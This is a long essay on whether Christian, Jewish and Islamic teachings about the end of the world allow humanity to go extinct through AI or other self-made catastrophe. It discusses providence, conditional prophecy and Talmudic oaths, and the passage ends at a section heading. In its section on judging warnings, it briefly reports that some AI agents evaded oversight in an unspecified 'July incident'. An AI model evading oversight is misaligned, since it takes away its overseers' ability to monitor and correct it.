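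They think the date can move, partly because Jesus taught his disciples to pray for God's kingdom to come. This is weak evidence, because the same prayer asks for God's will to be done, and few Christians infer that God might otherwise change his mind about what he wants. The second letter of Peter is better evidence, because its writer says God is waiting so that people can repent, and speaks of Christians "hastening" the day.

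Early Christian writers also offer some support. In the second century, Justin Martyr wrote that God was delaying the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it. Tertullian, a generation or two later, wrote that Christians prayed for the emperors and for the end to be delayed. The priest whom McLaughlin answered quotes both men in *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*. Yet Tertullian also complained about Christians who prayed for a delay when they should have prayed for the end to come sooner, and Cyprian, in the third century, thought that Christians did hasten it by saying the Lord's Prayer. Tertullian's two passages contradict each other about what to pray for, and he wrote the first to persuade Roman rulers that Christians were good subjects. But in both he assumes that prayer might affect the date. None of the three men suggests in these passages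 that people could prevent the end altogether.

Gaine objects that Hays and his colleagues blur the difference between a true prophecy and a successful one. If Jesus merely assumed that people would repent, and they didn't, it is hard to see what was true about his prophecy. Drawing on Aquinas, Gaine suggests that Jesus may have known that the preaching and repentance of his own day were leading to an early return, which was true even though they did not continue as they had begun. But Gaine admits that he has to identify these causes from the fact that their later absence delayed the return, and the same reasoning could rescue almost any failed prediction.

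Perriman, in *Where is the promise of his coming?*, points out that people in Jeremiah's main example avert a disaster by repenting, whereas Hays, reversing the precedent, has them postpone a blessing by failing to repent. Jeremiah 18:9–10 does cover blessings, but there God withdraws them from people who turn to evil and says nothing about postponing them. Perriman also notes that in 2 Peter 3:9 God is patient "towards you", which he takes to mean particular churches that false teachers were leading astray. On that reading, the writer was explaining a short delay and gave no hint that it might last two thousand years.

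The priest relies on Hays to argue that, if the end depends on human cooperation, humanity might fail so badly that it never gets there. Hays and his colleagues do not go that far, since they make only the date of the end depend on people, not the event itself. But their view raises a problem, because Christ's return depends on people repenting, and nobody could repent if AI had killed everyone first. So either God ensures that humanity survives until enough people have responded, however long that takes, or human beings can prevent him from keeping his promise. Hays says that God has committed himself to completing history with human cooperation, which suggests the first.

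### Foretelling doom in order to prevent it

Some twentieth-century philosophers also treated warnings of catastrophe as a way to prevent it, but without appealing to revelation. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people deciding about powerful technologies should pay more attention to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. One of his reasons was that people may gamble with what is theirs, such as their savings, but not with the existence of humanity, however great the prize. He also wrote that doomsayers speak in order to stop the disaster, so it would be grossly unjust to mock them afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

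Jonas's rule would count heavily against racing to build a superintelligence in the hope that it will cure diseases. It is less helpful when both building one and not building one could end in doom. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence could stop an engineered plague can describe a scenario in which everyone dies because people were too cautious. Choosing between the two scenarios requires judging which is more likely, and Jonas's rule was meant to work without good estimates of that.

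Günther Anders, who spent much of his life writing against nuclear weapons, retold the story of Noah in a 1961 parable. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if a relative had died. A curious crowd asks him who is dead and when it happened. He tells them that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. Nobody will be left to mourn them after the flood, so he has come to do it now. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build the ark, so that Noah's words will become false.

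The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy turned this parable into a theory, which he calls enlightened doomsaying. He thinks people often know that a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it, because as long as they might still avert it, it seems only one possibility among many. He proposes that they instead treat it as fated and work back from that future to what they should do today. The obvious objection is that a disaster people can prevent was never certain. Dupuy allows for this by saying that the catastrophe will happen barring an accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks works because annihilation seems fated yet keeps narrowly failing to occur.

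This would be bad advice for people who warn about AI. Hubinger would have to present extinction within a decade as fated, which he does not believe, and if humanity were still here in 2036, people would have good reason to ignore the next warning. Fatalism might also speed up the race, because a company that is sure someone will build a superintelligence has a reason to get there first. The king of Nineveh took his warning seriously without being a fatalist, and ordered a fast because he thought repentance might save the city.

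### Telling a heeded warning from a baseless one

Any doomsayer whose disaster fails to arrive can use Jonas's defence, even a crank. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, calculated that Christ would return to judge the world on 21 May 2011, and his message went up on 5,000 billboards. Hays recounts that people sold their homes to support the campaign and that some terrified listeners tried to kill themselves. When nothing happened that day, Camping announced that the judgment had begun spiritually and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. He could instead have said that God had relented, and nobody could have proved him wrong.

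Aquinas's account suggests a better test of a warning than waiting for the outcome. If the warning describes where present causes are leading, people can examine those causes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists later measured the damage, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. The danger was real even though the worst did not happen. Camping, by contrast, relied only on arithmetic and identified no cause that anyone could inspect or remove.

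Another test is to compare people who heeded a warning with people who didn't. Before 2000, programmers repaired huge numbers of computer systems that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on New Year's Day. Very little went wrong in Italy or South Korea either, which had prepared much less. This suggests some of the alarm was excessive, although those countries also benefited from repairs software companies made elsewhere. Nobody can make this comparison for human extinction, because there is only one humanity.

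Survival alone will be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a woman thinks the risk over ten years is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If the decade passes safely, and nobody has done anything to reduce the danger, then by Bayes's theorem her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. If people have made AI safer in the meantime, it should fall even less.

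So it is better to judge the warnings by the causes they describe. On that basis, the AI warnings are much stronger than Camping's but weaker than Molina and Rowland's. Researchers can test whether AI agents evade oversight, and some did in the July incident, but the steps from evasion to everyone's death are much harder to check.

People who issue warnings are easier to judge if they say beforehand what would remove the danger and when they expect it to strike. Amodei has partly done this by calling for a slowdown and making a forecast about a swarm of agents. If nothing of the kind has happened by September 2027, when the forecast runs out, how we judge him should depend on what the companies did. If they slowed down and secured their agents, he may have been right to warn them. If they carried on as before, he cannot say that they listened, and people should trust his next forecast somewhat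 less.

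## Could providence allow humanity to destroy itself?

The warnings about AI describe where human choices are leading. A believer who finds them credible still has to ask whether God would let those choices lead to extinction. The answer depends partly on how God governs what people freely do, and Christians have given at least five accounts of this.

| Account | How God governs free acts | Could people destroy humanity? | What could still rule it out |
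|---|---|---|---|
| Thomism | He causes each act by working through the person who does it | Only if God's plan permits it | A plan that needs humanity to last, or a promise |
| Reformed theology | He ordains every act, and people do it willingly | Only if God has ordained it | A promise, or people still to be born whom God means to save |
| Molinism | He knows what each person would choose in any situation, and arranges the situations | Only if God chose a world in which they do | God's choice of a different world |
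| Open theism | He leaves people free and does not know for certain what they will choose | Yes, unless God steps in | God's decision to step in |
| Process theology | He persuades people and cannot compel them | Yes | Only what people and other creatures do |

### When everything falls within God's plan

Aquinas, whose followers are called Thomists, argues that God plans everything himself, down to the smallest detail, but carries out much of the plan through creatures, known as secondary causes (*Question 22. The providence of God*, another part of the *Summa*). God doesn't need their help, but he wants them to have the dignity of causing things. The plan includes free choices, because a person's will could not act unless God were also causing it to act. Aquinas compares God to a master who sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. The servants think they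 have met by chance, but the master arranged it.

This doesn't make people safe. In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of another of his major works, Aquinas writes that providence does not stop created things from failing. God permits some failures for the good of the whole, since lions could not live if no animals died, and there would be no patient martyrs without persecutors. Aquinas also notes that individuals die and others replace them, which keeps the species going. This example doesn't cover extinction, in which nothing replaces the individuals that die.

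Aquinas has a reason to think God would preserve whole species. In *Whether the number of the predestined is certain?*, he compares God to a builder who decides how many rooms a house will have but not how many stones. Species are like the rooms, and individual oxen and flies are like the stones. But biologists estimate that more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so God evidently did not intend each of them to last. Aquinas also makes an exception of human beings. He thinks God wants them as individuals, and not merely to continue the species, because their souls are immortal. God could therefore have all the people he wanted, in heaven, even after humans had died out on earth.

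Reformed Christians, who follow the tradition of John Calvin, put even more weight on God's decision. English and Scottish churchmen drew up *The Westminster Confession of Faith* in the 1640s. According to its third chapter, God has unchangeably ordained whatever comes to pass, yet he is not the author of sin and does no violence to anyone's will. *The Reformed Faith*, Shaw's commentary on the Confession, explains that people are free as long as they act on their own inclinations and nobody compels them. On this view, an engineer who releases a dangerous AI because he wants to be rich acts freely, even if God ordained long ago that he would. Critics answer that a person who could not have done otherwise is not free.

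Many Christians take comfort from the thought that God is in control, but that belief alone doesn't settle whether AI will cause human extinction. If God ordains everything, then he ordained the Black Death, and if AI kills everyone he will have ordained that too. To learn what God has decided, a Reformed Christian has to rely on what he has revealed. The Confession states that God sets bounds to the sins he permits and takes special care of the church. That care would be a reason to doubt that humanity will go extinct if it includes keeping the church alive on earth.

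The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina thought control of this kind destroyed freedom. In his *Concordia* (1588), he defines a free agent as one who can still act or not act when everything needed for acting is in place. God therefore can't settle what a free person will choose. But Molina thought God knew, before he created anything, what every possible person would freely choose in every possible situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains that this is called middle knowledge because it comes between God's natural knowledge, of what must or could be so, and his free knowledge, of the world he has chosen to make.

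With middle knowledge, God could protect humanity without overriding anyone's choices. Suppose he knew that Stanislav Petrov would freely judge the Soviet missile warning to be false, and that a more nervous officer would have believed it. He would only have needed to make sure that Petrov was on duty. He could do the same with the people who test AI systems. However, God doesn't choose what people would freely do, and it might simply be true that any people with the means to destroy themselves would eventually use them. Even then, he could create a world in which nobody could get those means. Molina's Dominican opponents objected that nothing could make such facts true before God had decided anything. In 1607, after ten years of hearings in Rome, Pope Paul V let both sides keep their views and forbade them to call each other heretics.

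If people did wipe themselves out, Thomists, Reformed Christians and Molinists would all have to accept that God could have prevented it and had planned to permit it. (Why a good God would do so is a problem for theodicy.)

### When God takes risks

Open theists agree with Molina about freedom but deny that God has middle knowledge, or any certain knowledge of what free people will do. They think he could control everything but has chosen not to. Their evidence comes largely from biblical stories in which God changes his mind, and their website opentheism.info cites two that bear on survival. In Exodus 32, God tells Moses he will destroy the Israelites and start again with Moses alone, and Moses talks him out of it. In 1 Samuel 13:13, King Saul learns that God had meant his dynasty to last but has changed the plan because Saul disobeyed.

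Someone who reads the Bible this way should have less confidence in the promise of survival, because God might withdraw that too. The story in Exodus is also disturbing because Moses was a descendant of Abraham, so God could have killed every other Israelite and still kept his promise to give Abraham descendants.

The God of open theism still knows everything about the present, so he would know what an AI was planning even if the engineers who trained it did not, and he has the power to stop it. Open theists disagree about what he has resolved to guarantee. John Sanders emphasises that some of the specific things God wants may never happen. According to Patheos' *Greg Boyd’s warfare theology part 6*, Boyd expects history to end with evil banished and everyone who has accepted God's love rejoicing with him. An open theist can agree with McLaughlin that humanity will last until then, but on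 the grounds that God will step in if he has to, since he cannot foresee that people will avoid disaster by themselves.

Process theologians, who follow the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's *Process and Reality* (1929), believe that God could not forcibly stop humanity from destroying itself, even if he wanted to. In their view, God offers each creature the best possibility open to it at every moment, but he cannot make the creature accept. He could appeal to the consciences of people building a dangerous AI, but if they ignored him, he could not switch it off. Appealing to the AI itself would probably not work, because process thinkers usually regard a computer as a collection of parts with no experience of its own.

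Whitehead suggests that God keeps in his own experience everything of value that has ever happened. That would be some consolation if humanity died out, but it doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive. A process theologian also has to treat Christ's return to living people as a symbol or, at best, a hope, and most Christians are unwilling to concede that much.

### Until the number is complete

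An older doctrine seems to offer Thomists and Reformed Christians another guarantee. In Revelation 6:11, the souls of the martyrs ask God how long he will wait to avenge them and are told to wait until their number is complete. Augustine taught that God would fill the places of the fallen angels with human beings. Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury, argued in *Cur Deus Homo* (finished in 1098) that God will renew the world only when the number of people he has chosen is complete, and that he will not delay once it is. On this view, history lasts as long as it takes to produce everyone God intends to save.

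Aquinas agrees that the number of the elect is fixed. He mentions theories that it equals the number of angels who fell, of those who stayed loyal, or of all the angels God created, but he prefers to say that only God knows it. The Westminster Confession adds that nothing can increase or reduce it. In *De veritate*, Aquinas explains that if someone loses the heavenly crown his goodness had earned, God gives it to another person to make up the number.

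If the doctrine is true, humanity cannot die out before everyone God means to save has been born. If some of those people will be born in the year 3000, no AI can kill everyone before then. But nobody knows whether God means to save anyone born that late. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far, and for all anyone can tell, that is nearly enough. If AI killed everyone next year, the doctrine would imply that the number of people God means to save had been reached. Anselm expects God to renew the world as soon as that number is reached, so his version rules out an earth that goes on for ages without people, but not a disaster that kills everyone the day before the renewal.

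Augustine even welcomed one way humans might bring their own history to an end. In *On the Good of Marriage*, he answers people who asked what would become of the human race if everyone gave up sex. He wishes everyone would, provided they did it out of love for God, because the City of God would fill sooner and the world would end sooner. He does not worry about the people who would never be born, presumably because he is sure that God would still have everyone he wanted.

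The doctrine would be more reassuring if the number were fixed but people's choices were not. Some open theists have considered whether God could guarantee that a certain number of people will come to love him without settling which people. He would then have to keep humanity going until that many had done so. Aquinas rejected a similar view because it would mean that God had not chosen anyone in particular.

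### A power that earlier Christians did not have

The Durham priest McLaughlin argued with is Peter Wygnański, who posted *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* in November 2022 under the name Peter Wyg. He thinks all these doctrines took shape before humanity became the greatest danger to itself, in July 1945, when scientists tested the first atomic bomb. Günther Anders, who retold the story of Noah, called this new power *potestas annihilationis*, the power to reduce to nothing. Wygnański adopts the name and sees the power as the opposite of God's power to create from nothing. It now includes engineered diseases and misaligned AI.

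Wygnański argues that trust in God was once the right attitude to humanity's long-term future, since no generation could do much about it. He says believers must now combine trust with action, as they already do when they look after their health. He finds a precedent in Luke's gospel, where Jesus first sends his disciples out with no purse or bag but later, when their mission has become harder, tells them to take both.

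Wygnański's main argument is an analogy between humanity and a young believer. God calls the believer to a holy life, but the believer is free to squander the calling. Even Augustine, who thought that perseverance in faith was entirely God's gift, held that a man who does not persevere fails through his own fault. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared humanity to an adolescent who is just strong enough to get into serious trouble, and Wygnański adds that this adolescent has a calling from God. God wants humanity to flourish, perhaps for millions of years, and promised Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. But if humanity can fail completely, as a believer can, its extinction might be "humanly, not divinely, caused".

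Wygnański recognises that this is new and presents it as a development of doctrine. The phrase comes from John Henry Newman, who argued in 1845 that Christian teaching can grow over time and proposed tests to tell growth from corruption. Wygnański appeals to two of them, that true doctrine can absorb new knowledge and that its principles stay the same. His view has a harder time passing another of Newman's tests, that a true development preserves earlier teaching rather than reversing it. If the church has always taught that Christ will return to living people, saying that there may be no one left alive would reverse that teaching.

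An Anglican commenter objected to the appeal to Newman for a different reason, saying that it turns doctrine into whatever Rome wants. Wygnański replied that the appeal was partly rhetorical, because Catholic theologians need a lot of persuading to accept anything new. In any case, Newman's theory could show only that the church may adopt the idea, not that the idea is true.

He also seems to misread Aquinas in claiming that Aquinas considered a universe without humanity an impossible supposition. If the claim were correct, it would be good evidence that older theologians had never faced the question. In the passage he probably means, from Aquinas's first disputed question on truth, the supposition Aquinas calls impossible is that things might exist without any mind at all, human or divine. Aquinas also discusses the absence of human minds alone, and doesn't call that impossible.

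### Can a species fail as a person can?

When McLaughlin objected that Christ will return to people who are alive, Wygnański replied that Christians have long lived with a similar tension. God hopes to save each person, yet people can be lost, and even those with profound faith look both ways before crossing the street. He saw humanity's freedom to fail as an extension of each person's, and he was optimistic that theologians could explain it.

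McLaughlin answered with his distinction between what God has revealed about individuals and about the species. He argued that theologians who discuss lost individuals are asking how something God has revealed can be true, whereas Wygnański is in effect asking how something God has revealed might be false. McLaughlin thought the case of Judas was closer, because Jesus had foretold that Judas would betray him, and theologians have debated whether Judas was free not to. That case does not help Wygnański, since Judas did betray Jesus. Wygnański did not answer this in the thread.

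Another commenter suggested that humanity's survival might be certain only in the way that a man can be certain he will finish the comment he is writing, because he will choose to. McLaughlin thought this left God out. Christians believe that God is active in the world, so if everyone died before Christ returned, people's choices would not be the whole explanation. God must also have acted differently from how he said he would.

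McLaughlin has the stronger argument. Wygnański's analogy is a good answer to the claim that a loving father would never let his children destroy themselves. If God lets people lose eternal life, which is far worse than dying, then his love for humanity is not enough to show that he would prevent its extinction. But McLaughlin argues from what God has announced, and the loss of individuals has no bearing on whether God will do what he has announced.

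Wygnański cites Augustine's book on perseverance, but it makes his own position harder to defend. Augustine argues that God gives some people the gift of perseverance, and that they will certainly persevere, though they do so willingly. If so, God can guarantee that a particular person will not fail, and he could also guarantee that humanity will not destroy itself. To find out whether he has, a Christian has to go back to the texts about Christ's return.

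The analogy also has a weakness that McLaughlin does not mention. A believer who squanders his calling has himself to blame, but humanity does not make decisions as one person does. If a few hundred engineers built an AI that killed everyone, nearly all of the eight billion dead would have had no part in the failure.

Hays and his colleagues treat the date of Christ's return as conditional. Wygnański could also defend his conclusion by treating the return itself as conditional, and McLaughlin would then have no fixed announcement to appeal to. But this would be a much bigger change to Catholic teaching than the one Wygnański wanted to justify. His next article, which Durham University lists for 2024, is about what might motivate people to protect humanity's future, which is worth knowing whether he or McLaughlin is right.

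### Did people have to lose their faith to imagine extinction?

McLaughlin doubts that Christians can ever absorb the idea of human extinction, because he thinks it came from secular science and ethics. He cites the historian Thomas Moynihan, who argues in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020) that before the Enlightenment two assumptions kept people from thinking that any species could disappear for good. One was the principle of plenitude, which held that whatever can exist will exist at some time, so a lost species would come back or live on elsewhere. The other was that the universe was moral through and through. Then geologists discovered that the earth had been through catastrophes, people who studied population came to see humanity as one precarious species among others, and the mathematics of probability let people assess distant dangers.

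Some ancient Greeks imagined that humanity would die out, usually to appear again later. Émile Torres argues in *Human Extinction* (2023) that after Christianity spread, belief in immortal souls and in God's plan for the end made extinction almost inconceivable. That changed in the nineteenth century, when many educated people lost their faith and physicists worked out that the earth would one day be too cold for life.

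*Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, faults Moynihan for presenting the discovery of extinction as a triumph of reason and for sharing the techno-optimism of the space tycoons he criticises. This may be fair to his attitude, but it does not show that his history is wrong.

A better criticism is that Christians found extinction less unthinkable than this history suggests. Augustine answered people who had asked what would happen if everyone stopped having children. In Matthew 24:22, Jesus speaks of days that nobody would survive. But Christians could hardly imagine humanity ending against God's will.

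It is also doubtful that faith had to weaken first. In the 1780s Thomas Jefferson, who was not an orthodox Christian, denied that any animal species had ever died out, and thought that mammoths might still be living in the north of America. In 1796 Georges Cuvier, a Protestant, used fossils to argue that the mammoth was extinct. Several of the leading British geologists of the next generation were clergymen, and they too came to accept extinction because of the fossil evidence. In *X-Risk*, a review of Moynihan's book of the same name, Maheshwari describes how the discovery of prehistoric extinctions cast doubt on Leibniz's claim that this is the best possible world, and suggested that humanity might still be here only by accident.

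Fossils of extinct species refute the argument that humanity will survive because God's care for his creation leads him to preserve every species. They have no bearing on a promise he made to human beings in particular.

Even if Moynihan and Torres were right about everything, the doctrine of providence could still be true. A man who is sure that a bridge is sound will not think about what would happen if it fell. He may start to when he loses confidence, but the bridge's soundness does not depend on his confidence. McLaughlin makes a related mistake when he treats awareness of extinction as purely secular and impossible for Christians to incorporate into their thinking. Biologists can work out whether a disease could kill everyone, and the answer does not depend on whether they believe in God.

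The history weakens the support that a believer might reasonably draw from Christian agreement for her reading of Paul and the creed. Christians have agreed for most of two thousand years that humanity will last until the end God has appointed. But if hardly any of them had considered that people might destroy humanity first, they never weighed the two possibilities against each other, and their agreement should add little to her confidence.

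## What do Jewish and Islamic teachings about the end allow?

The best Christian argument for human survival is that Christ will return to people who are still alive. Jews do not expect this, so they need other grounds for confidence. Muslims expect Jesus to return, as a prophet rather than the son of God, in a series of events that must happen before the last day. Neither Judaism nor Islam has a pope who could settle what its teachings imply about AI, so believers have to work from old texts written with floods, tyrants and famines in mind.

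### Does God's oath cover fire?

God's promise to Noah mentions only a flood. The Talmud, the collection of law and legend that rabbis in Babylonia completed in about the sixth century, contains two stories about people who tried to work out what else the promise covers.

AlHaTorah prints one of them (Zevachim 116a) with its commentaries. When God gives Israel the Torah at Mount Sinai, the noise frightens kings all over the world. They gather around Balaam, a gentile prophet, and ask whether another flood is coming. Balaam tells them that God has sworn never to send one. They ask whether God might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam answers that God has also sworn not to destroy all flesh, by any means.

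The other story (Sotah 11a) is about Pharaoh's advisers, who want to kill the Israelites without suffering the same fate. Brand explains in *Pharaoh's Strategy, Miriam's Watchfulness, and Divine Retribution* that they reject fire and the sword because God uses both in judgment. They decide to drown the Israelite babies, since God has sworn not to send another flood. But the oath only rules out flooding the whole world, not a single nation, and the Egyptians drown in the Red Sea.

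The advisers seem to have assumed that God could still punish them with fire, which Balaam's answer appears to rule out. *Zevachim 111-117* (Weinbach, 2003) gives the solution of Maharsha, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, which is that God has ruled out destroying the whole world by any means but may destroy one nation by fire or water. In a midrash, a rabbinic expansion of the Bible, Abraham makes a similar argument when he pleads for Sodom, accusing God of evading the oath by using fire instead of water. God burned Sodom anyway, which fits Maharsha's view, since Sodom was only a city.

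A Jew who accepts this reading has a much broader promise than the wording of Genesis suggests. The reading is a little strained, because Balaam takes the words "to destroy all flesh" from a sentence about water. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, gives Balaam a better reason, explaining that God has sworn to be king over his creatures forever and not to destroy them.

However, all this concerns what God will do. The Talmud's second explanation of how the Egyptians could drown despite the oath is that God would not bring a flood to them, but they could come and fall into one. The rabbis were talking about one army, but if the same is true of everyone, God could keep his oath while humanity brought disaster on itself. Maharsha's solution doesn't address this possibility, because he distinguishes the world from a nation, not God's acts from human ones.

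The Talmud also records a narrower oath. In Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah Mishnah 09*, Rav Ḥinnana bar Pappa has God say that he has sworn not to destroy the Jewish people. If some Jews always survive, so does humanity, but this oath too binds only God. Jeremiah's promise that Israel will always be a nation is more useful because it applies whoever threatens Israel.

### Six thousand years

Rav Ketina, one of the rabbis in Hadran's *Sanhedrin 97*, says the world will last six thousand years and then lie in ruins for a thousand. The traditional Jewish calendar counts from the creation, and its year 5787 began in September 2026, so the six thousand years end in 2240. Anyone who treated this as a timetable could dismiss Hubinger's warning about the next decade.

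It would be unwise to rely on this timetable. On the same page of the Talmud, Abaye says that the world will be in ruins for two thousand years, not one. Another rabbi hears of a scroll, found in the Roman archives, that puts the end of the world 4,291 years after creation, in about AD 531. The school of Elijah assigns the last two thousand of the six thousand years to the Messiah. Those years began in about AD 240, and according to the Talmud he has not come because of people's sins.

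The thousand years of ruin in Rav Ketina's saying also look like human extinction at a set time. But elsewhere the Talmud says that God will give the righteous wings like eagles in that period so that they can fly over the water. Maimonides treated Rav Ketina's saying as one man's opinion and denied that the world would ever end.

Some of the rabbis disliked speculation about when the end would come. Rabbi Yonatan curses people who calculate the date, because when it passes they conclude that the Messiah will never come. Rabbi Zeira begs his colleagues to stop discussing it, saying that the Messiah, a lost object and a scorpion all turn up when nobody is looking for them.

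### Can people prevent their own redemption?

Rav, a leading Babylonian rabbi of the third century, thought that all the predicted dates had passed and that redemption now depended only on repentance and good deeds. His colleague Shmuel disagreed. "It is sufficient for the mourner to endure in his mourning," he said, which most readers take to mean that Israel's suffering in exile is enough. In Rashi's first interpretation, Yeshivat Har Etzion explains, the mourner is God himself, who will not hold back his help forever even if Israel fails to repent.

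Rabbi Eliezer and Rabbi Yehoshua had argued about the same thing more than a century earlier. Eliezer held that God would not redeem the Jewish people unless they repented. Yehoshua replied that if they did not, God would give them a king whose decrees were as harsh as Haman's, and they would repent. The two men traded biblical verses. In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 98*, Yehoshua finally quotes an oath in Daniel 12:7 that sets a time for the end, and Eliezer has no answer.

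A later rabbi, Yehoshua ben Levi, found a compromise in Isaiah 60:22, where God says of the redemption, "in its time I will hasten it." He read this to mean that God will hasten the redemption if people deserve it, and that otherwise it will come in its time.

If redemption has a latest possible date, and God means to redeem a living people, then humanity has to last until that date. But people might put off repentance forever, so if redemption depends entirely on it, the hope of redemption is no assurance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. Christians who believe the date of Christ's return is conditional face much the same problem. Eliezer's silence and the later compromise both favour a fixed limit. Machon Meir's *Redemption Without T'shuva* is a modern statement of that view, in which redemption advances at God's pace whatever the nation's spiritual state.

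Even so, Yehoshua's version is not very comforting. Haman ordered the killing of every Jew in the Persian empire, and people who need a threat like that to make them repent have to live through it. The rabbis Ulla and Rabba hoped that the Messiah would come after they were dead. Abaye reminded Rabba that Torah study and acts of kindness were supposed to protect people from the sufferings of that time, but Rabba feared that his sins would cancel the protection.

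Rabbi Hillel (not the famous sage of that name) rejected the expectation of a Messiah because he thought King Hezekiah had already fulfilled the prophecies. According to the Steinsaltz Center (2017), Rashi took him to mean that God would redeem Israel without a human leader. On that interpretation, even Rabbi Hillel expected Israel to still exist when God redeemed it.

### Nobody to repair the world

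The rabbis also imagined human beings destroying the world. In Sefaria's *Midrash Ecclesiastes Rabbah 7:13*, God leads Adam around the trees of Eden, tells him how beautiful they are, and warns him not to destroy the world, because nobody will repair it after him. The midrash then blames Adam for the death of Moses, which implies that people can suffer in a world that others ruined. It compares Moses to a boy born in prison who asks the king what crime he committed and learns that he is there because of his mother's.

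Zion concludes in *The Natural World Threatened by Human Destruction* that people can ruin the world but can't repair it, so restraint is urgent. This conclusion fits human extinction from AI much better than it fits pollution, which people can sometimes clean up.

God gave Adam this warning long before he swore his oath to Noah, but the two are consistent. God can promise not to destroy the world and still warn people that they might destroy it. The rabbis who compiled the midrash, perhaps in the eighth century, also knew about the oath and still thought the warning worth passing on.

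Jewish law forbids people to count on being rescued. Rabbi Yannai taught that nobody should stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle, because it may not come, and if it does, God will deduct it from the person's merits (Shabbat 32a). Another passage (Kiddushin 39b) tells of a boy whose father sent him up a ladder to fetch some chicks. The boy obeyed his father and shooed away the mother bird. The Torah promises long life for each of these acts, yet he fell on the way down and died. The rabbis suggest that the promise refers to the world to come. They also suggest that the ladder was rickety, and that people should not rely on a miracle where harm is likely. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks God has promised humanity a long life might still want to guard against extinction from AI.

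Jewish law also imposes a duty to save life, which overrides almost every other commandment, including the Sabbath, even when the danger is uncertain. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must clear the rubble even if they don't know whether anyone is under it or still alive (Mishnah Yoma 8:7). By this standard, a 10% chance of everyone's death is more than enough to require action.

Some later authorities set limits. In the eighteenth century, Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, refused to allow an autopsy that might have helped doctors treat future patients, because no actual patient was waiting for the result. On his view, a speculative danger does not suspend the law. But slowing down AI would not require suspending the law, because it would not break the Sabbath or any other commandment. The ordinary duty to remove hazards, which the Torah illustrates with a railing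 around a flat roof, would be enough reason to do it.

### The Hour and its signs

Muslims call the end of the world the Hour. In Qur'an 7:187, God tells Muhammad to say that only God knows when it will come, and that it will come suddenly. Most of what Muslims believe about the events before it comes from hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Scholars grade hadiths by the reliability of the people who passed them on. Sunnis, who are the great majority of Muslims, put the most trust in the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj.

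One hadith in Muslim's collection lists ten signs of the Hour, and a longer one describes several of them in order. A false messiah, the Dajjal, deceives people. Jesus descends near Damascus, kills the Dajjal, and leads the believers to safety from Gog and Magog, two destructive peoples whom God then wipes out. The earth becomes extraordinarily fertile. Eventually God sends a gentle wind that takes the soul of every believer, and the Hour comes upon the wicked people who remain.

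If these events will happen, AI can't kill everyone first. There must be people for the Dajjal to deceive, believers for Jesus to lead and sinners still alive when the Hour comes unexpectedly. Like McLaughlin's argument from Paul, this argument applies to every means of destruction. It is also harder to explain away, because the events require a functioning society as well as a few survivors at the last moment.

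However, the Islamic account does include universal death. In Qur'an 39:68, an angel blows a trumpet and everyone in the heavens and on earth falls dead, except those whom God spares. At a second blast, the dead rise for judgment. This sequence therefore rules out human extinction before the Hour, when everyone still alive dies.

Most Sunni scholars regard the return of Jesus as certain because so many separate hadiths report it. The Qur'an is less clear, since the source of "knowledge of the Hour" in 43:61 could be either Jesus or the Qur'an itself. In 1942 Mahmud Shaltut, who later led al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, argued that the evidence was too weak to make the return of Jesus an article of faith. His was a minority view, but a Muslim who accepts it should be less sure of the sequence of events before the end. She would still have reason to expect Gog and Magog, whom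 the Qur'an itself mentions in 21:96.

Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, have a further reason for confidence. They believe the earth can never be without an imam, a guide appointed by God. In one of their most respected collections of teachings, an early imam teaches that if only two people were left on earth, one would be God's appointed guide.

### Catastrophes that the signs include

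The hadiths allow for terrible losses. In one that Muslim records, the Euphrates uncovers a mountain of gold before the Hour. People fight over it and ninety-nine in every hundred die, each having told himself that he might be the one who escapes. This describes an arms race well. In al-Bukhari's version, Muhammad advises anyone who is there to take none of the gold. He assumes that people can choose to stay out of the fight, even though it is prophesied.

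Another hadith in Muslim's collection comes closer to addressing self-destruction. Muhammad made three requests of God on behalf of his community. God agreed not to destroy it through two natural disasters, famine and drowning, but refused the third request, that Muslims not fight one another. The promise covers Muslims, not all of humanity, and the signs require some Muslims to survive in any case.

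### Could God replace humanity?

In Qur'an 14:19 and 35:16, God warns people that if he wills, he can remove them and bring a new creation, and he adds each time that this would not be difficult for him. These verses describe his power but don't reveal that he intends to use it. A Muslim can therefore hold that God could have ended humanity at any time, and that he has announced, through the signs of the Hour, that he will not do so before the Hour comes.

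The verses do refute a different argument, that God would never let humanity perish because it is too precious or because his plans depend on it. In 35:15, just before one of the warnings, God tells people that they need him and that he is free of need. A Muslim's confidence that humanity will survive therefore has to rest on what God has said he will do. The verse also counts against the argument that an AI could not replace human beings because God made them the crown of creation.

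In 35:45, God also explains why people are still here. If he punished them for everything they had done, he would leave no living creature on the earth, but he gives them respite until an appointed time. This may be the Qur'an's closest parallel to God's oath after the flood, and it has a similar limit, because God postpones only his own punishment.

### Vicegerents, camels and palm shoots

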